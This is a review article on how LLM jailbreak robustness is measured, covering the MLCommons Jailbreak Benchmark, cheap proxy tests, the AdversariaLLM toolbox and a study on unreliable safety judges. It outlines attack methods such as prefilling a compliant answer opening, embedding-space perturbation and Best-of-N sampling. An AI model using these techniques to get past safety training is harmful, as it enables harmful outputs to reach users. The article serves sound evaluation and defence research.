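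MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has moved towards the kind of testing that Beyer and colleagues want. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), released in October 2026, tested eight models with 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% when the models received the prompts in plain form to 18.65% when they received the same prompts inside various attacks.

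The benchmark does not cite the position paper, so the similarities are not evidence of influence. The ICML version of the position paper cites an earlier MLCommons document on jailbreak testing, from February 2026.

Maple and colleagues' own experience supports one of its main complaints. They could not always reproduce the success rates that an attack's inventors had reported, partly because studies define success differently. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others require the answer to fulfil the harmful request.

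They also checked their automatic judge against human labels, most of which came from a single person, and published its error rates. The judge missed 16.4% of harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These rates can't apply to the main test, where the judge flagged only 18.65% of all answers. At the published rates, it would have flagged 37.9% even if every answer had been safe. The human-labelled answers must have been harder to judge than those in the main test, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the results.

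Maple and colleagues withheld each model's results for each kind of harm because they could not give proper margins of error. A model that gave unsafe answers to 12 of 24 prompts in the plain test would have a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 71% for its rate of unsafe answers. Withholding the results was reasonable because they could easily have misled people about which model was safer.

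The benchmark also falls short of the position paper's recommendations because it has only 264 prompts, which is within the range that Beyer and colleagues consider too small, and does not report overrefusal. Measuring overrefusal would help explain why three models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than in the plain test. The models may have recognised the attacks and refused, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have misread their answers. Putting harmless requests inside the same attacks would show whether the models were refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak, and Maple and colleagues say they may test this in future.

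The benchmark also keeps its attack prompts secret, to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training on them. This reduces leakage, but outside researchers can't repeat the test without special access. For version 1.1, Maple and colleagues plan to use a larger set of human labels, a new judge, and prompts from a private collection instead of a public one.

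## Studies and software for better robustness measurement

Beyer has also worked on the problems described in the position paper, in three studies and a software toolbox. The earliest study came out in February 2025, a month before the position paper, and deals with the amount of computation that testing requires.

### Predicting an expensive test from a cheap one

A thorough robustness test needs a lot of computation because the tester has to run many attacks on every harmful request. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) examined whether a test that needs much less computation could predict the result. Beyer is the first of the paper's four authors, who presented it at an ICLR 2025 workshop.

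For the compute-heavy test, they combined six known attacks into a battery that makes 727 attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. The battery succeeded on a request if any attempt produced an answer that two LLM judges both flagged as harmful. They ran it on 33 open models, nearly all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi. Each request took 1,731 seconds on an Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip, so testing one model on all 300 takes about six days.

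They compared the battery with three faster tests. The direct test sends the request unchanged and takes one greedy answer. The prefilling test supplies a compliant opening for the model's answer. The embedding-space test alters the numbers that represent the request inside the model, so it needs access to the model's internals. The first two took about a second per request and the third about five, making the direct test three orders of magnitude faster than the battery.

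Beyer and his co-authors used two kinds of correlation to measure how well the tests agreed. Linear correlation is 1 when plotting one test's success rates against the other's gives a rising straight line. Rank correlation applies the same formula to the models' ranks, so it is 1 whenever both tests put the models in the same order. Suppose the direct test succeeds on 0%, 1%, 2% and 20% of requests to four models, and the battery on 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%. The rank correlation is then 1, but the linear correlation is 0.77.

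Beyer and colleagues report a linear correlation of 0.86 and a rank correlation of 0.97 in the workshop version, and 0.87 and 0.94 in the February preprint. The two figures in each pair almost certainly come from different tests, since the embedding-space test predicted the battery's actual success rates better and the direct test ranked the models better.

The direct test ranks models well but greatly understates how often they fail. Its success rate was generally below 5%, except on models so weak that the battery succeeded almost every time. The battery makes 727 attempts at each request, so even if each attempt had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, independent of the others, it would succeed on about half the requests. The two tests still rank models similarly because a model that is easier to break tends to do worse on both. A developer could use the direct test to pick the most promising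 of several versions of a model, but couldn't use its success rate to estimate the risk from a determined attacker.

Even for ranking, the direct test was the best of the three only with 50 or more requests. If a model's true direct rate is 2%, more than half of tests with 30 requests will produce no successes, making the model look the same as a much safer one. Beyer and colleagues expect safer models to need more requests. At a true rate of 0.1%, even 300 requests would produce no successes about three-quarters of the time, so the method is least useful for the best-defended models.

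About a third of the 33 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that the researchers had given different amounts of safety training, which also limits the sample's variety. They say other researchers should check the results on larger models and other attacks. The correlation could also weaken if developers started training models specifically to pass the low-compute test.

Beyer is also first author of the ICLR 2026 sampling paper. According to TUM's page on the paper, judging a model by a single greedy answer overstates its robustness.

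### AdversariaLLM, a shared toolbox

The position paper had shown that small differences in code can change a test's result. To reduce this problem, Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025) released AdversariaLLM, a toolbox that combines datasets, models, attacks and judges in one program. Beyer is the first of its six authors.

One of its checks concerns prompts that no user could send. Many attack programs work with tokens, but a chatbot user can only type text, which the software splits into tokens. For example, the software might always turn the typed word "pancake" into one token, so no user could send "pan" and "cake" as separate tokens. An attack that needs those two tokens could succeed in an experiment but be impossible in practice.

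Older tools checked for this problem only within the text that the attack adds, so they missed cases where it occurs at the boundary with the surrounding words. AdversariaLLM checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 runs of one attack, it rejected 56.4% of candidate prompts, compared with 54.7% for an existing tool. The average difference is small, but the stricter check affected 94% of the runs.

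Other errors, like the whitespace mistake that the position paper describes, make a model look safer than it is. The toolbox corrects these too, along with chat templates and the special tokens that mark where a message ends.

Another problem is that researchers may change a model's answers by processing many prompts at once to save time. With greedy decoding, the answers should hardly change, but in a test of six models with the standard software, they matched those from processing each prompt alone for only the first 22 tokens on average. The toolbox's own code raised this average to 56. Much of the gain came from one model, R2D2, whose answers diverged almost immediately with the standard software. On Phi-3 mini, the new code did slightly worse. Even 56 tokens is only a few sentences, so processing prompts together could still affect whether an answer is harmful.

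For each run, the toolbox saves the settings, the model's answers, the judges' scores and the exact tokens the model received at every step. Saving the tokens matters because some chat templates insert the current date, so a researcher who repeats a test a month later may unknowingly send a different prompt. The toolbox also records the number of queries, the time and the amount of computation, with separate figures for finding a prompt and for generating answers to it. Researchers can use these records to compare attacks that use equal resources, as the position paper recommends.

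A companion package, JudgeZoo, contains 13 judges from earlier research and warns users when their settings differ from the original ones. Such differences can greatly affect results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify answers from six models using 12 versions of its instructions. The wording alone changed the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points.

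As of November 2025, *AdversariaLLM* was mainly for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. It did not directly support defences that developers add around a model, so it couldn't reproduce a test of a commercial chatbot with all its safeguards. Results could still vary slightly depending on the hardware. The toolbox can make results comparable across research groups only if other groups adopt it. Beyer's group used it for the attacks in its next study.

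### How often judges are right

The two judges compared in the position paper often disagreed, but without human labels the comparison couldn't show which was right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* adds those labels. Schwinn led the study, and Beyer is its third author. The paper appeared in March 2026, and ICML accepted it as a poster that year.

People who develop judges usually report high agreement with human raters, but researchers then use these judges on answers that may look quite different from the ones originally checked. Schwinn, Beyer and their co-authors describe three such changes. An attack can make a model produce strange or garbled text (attack shift), and each model has its own style (model shift). Topics also differ (data shift), and subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

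The researchers tested four open-weight models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B) on 100 of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests. They used five methods, including simply making the request. People labelled only the answers that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves, and a labelling company labelled another 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the company's assignments, they agreed with 95% of the decisions.

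The labels run from 1, an explicit refusal, to 5, full compliance, and anything from 3 upwards counts as harmful. The labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply, so even unworkable instructions could count as harmful. Despite this broad definition, only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) StrongREJECT's judge had therefore been wrong about nearly four in five of the answers, although that share depends partly on how many came from each attack.

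The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier. They used a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so that random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly higher, and the paper gives it as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

The judges' accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and model. On answers to direct requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for Gemma 3 27B. A researcher therefore can't measure a judge's error rate once and use it to correct every later result.

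Making a judge stricter or more lenient wouldn't help much either. The researchers checked this with AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

The comparison with a coin flip probably greatly understates how accurate these judges would be on all the answers from an ordinary test. Every harmless answer in the data had already misled one judge, and the screening removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. The researchers chose this design because most attack attempts fail, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up their budget. Because of this design, the study doesn't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT's judge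 missed.

The answers that the judge flags as harmful determine the attack success rate (ASR). To correct it, the researchers multiply the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. Suppose one attack has a reported ASR of 90% with 20% precision, and another has a reported ASR of 60% with 70% precision. The corrected rates are 18% and 42%, so the order reverses.

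They found a similar reversal with Best-of-N, an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts at a request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported ASR but the lowest ASR after correction, because false positives build up over so many attempts.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to correct for precision, which requires human labels for each combination of attack and model. Checking about 100 answers by hand, as the position paper suggests, would give a rough estimate. If 22 of 100 flagged answers were harmful, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 30%, which is wide but would still show that most of the reported successes were false.

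The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If each has a 20% chance of being harmful, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of N answers is harmful is

P = 1 − 0.8ᴺ

This gives 20% for one answer and 67% for five. The simple correction can therefore be too severe for an attack that produces many flagged answers. However, answers to the same request tend to be similar, so five flagged answers may be only slightly better evidence than one. If the model never gives a harmful answer to a particular request, any additional flagged answers are also false positives.

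Using several judges helps less than the position paper suggested. The researchers measured agreement with

S = 1 − H(p)

where p is the share of judges that flag an answer and H is the binary entropy, a measure of how evenly the votes split. With four judges, S is 1 if they all agree, about 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. For several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong. This also raises doubts about *Fast Proxies*, which counted an attack as successful when HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3 agreed. Its cheap tests may partly predict the judges' shared mistakes.

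The study comes with two new datasets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests whose answers the judges classified most accurately, which raises the judges' average accuracy to only 70%. Accuracy may be lower on new data, because the researchers chose the requests using the same labels they used to calculate this figure. A test limited to answers that are easy to judge could also miss subtler kinds of harm.

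JudgeStressTest contains 971 answers that at most one of the four judges classified correctly. It is meant for testing new judges and may prove the more useful of the two because better judges would improve tests on every topic.

The figures from *A Coin Flip for Safety* don't describe the leading AI systems of late 2026. The models it tested have 1 to 32 billion parameters and were already outdated when the paper appeared. The researchers left out proprietary models because companies change them without notice and often suspended accounts that submitted harmful requests. The four judges are also older, specialised models, and a current general-purpose model may well be more accurate. Zhang's results show that a newer judge can still be inconsistent, but they don't measure how often it is right.
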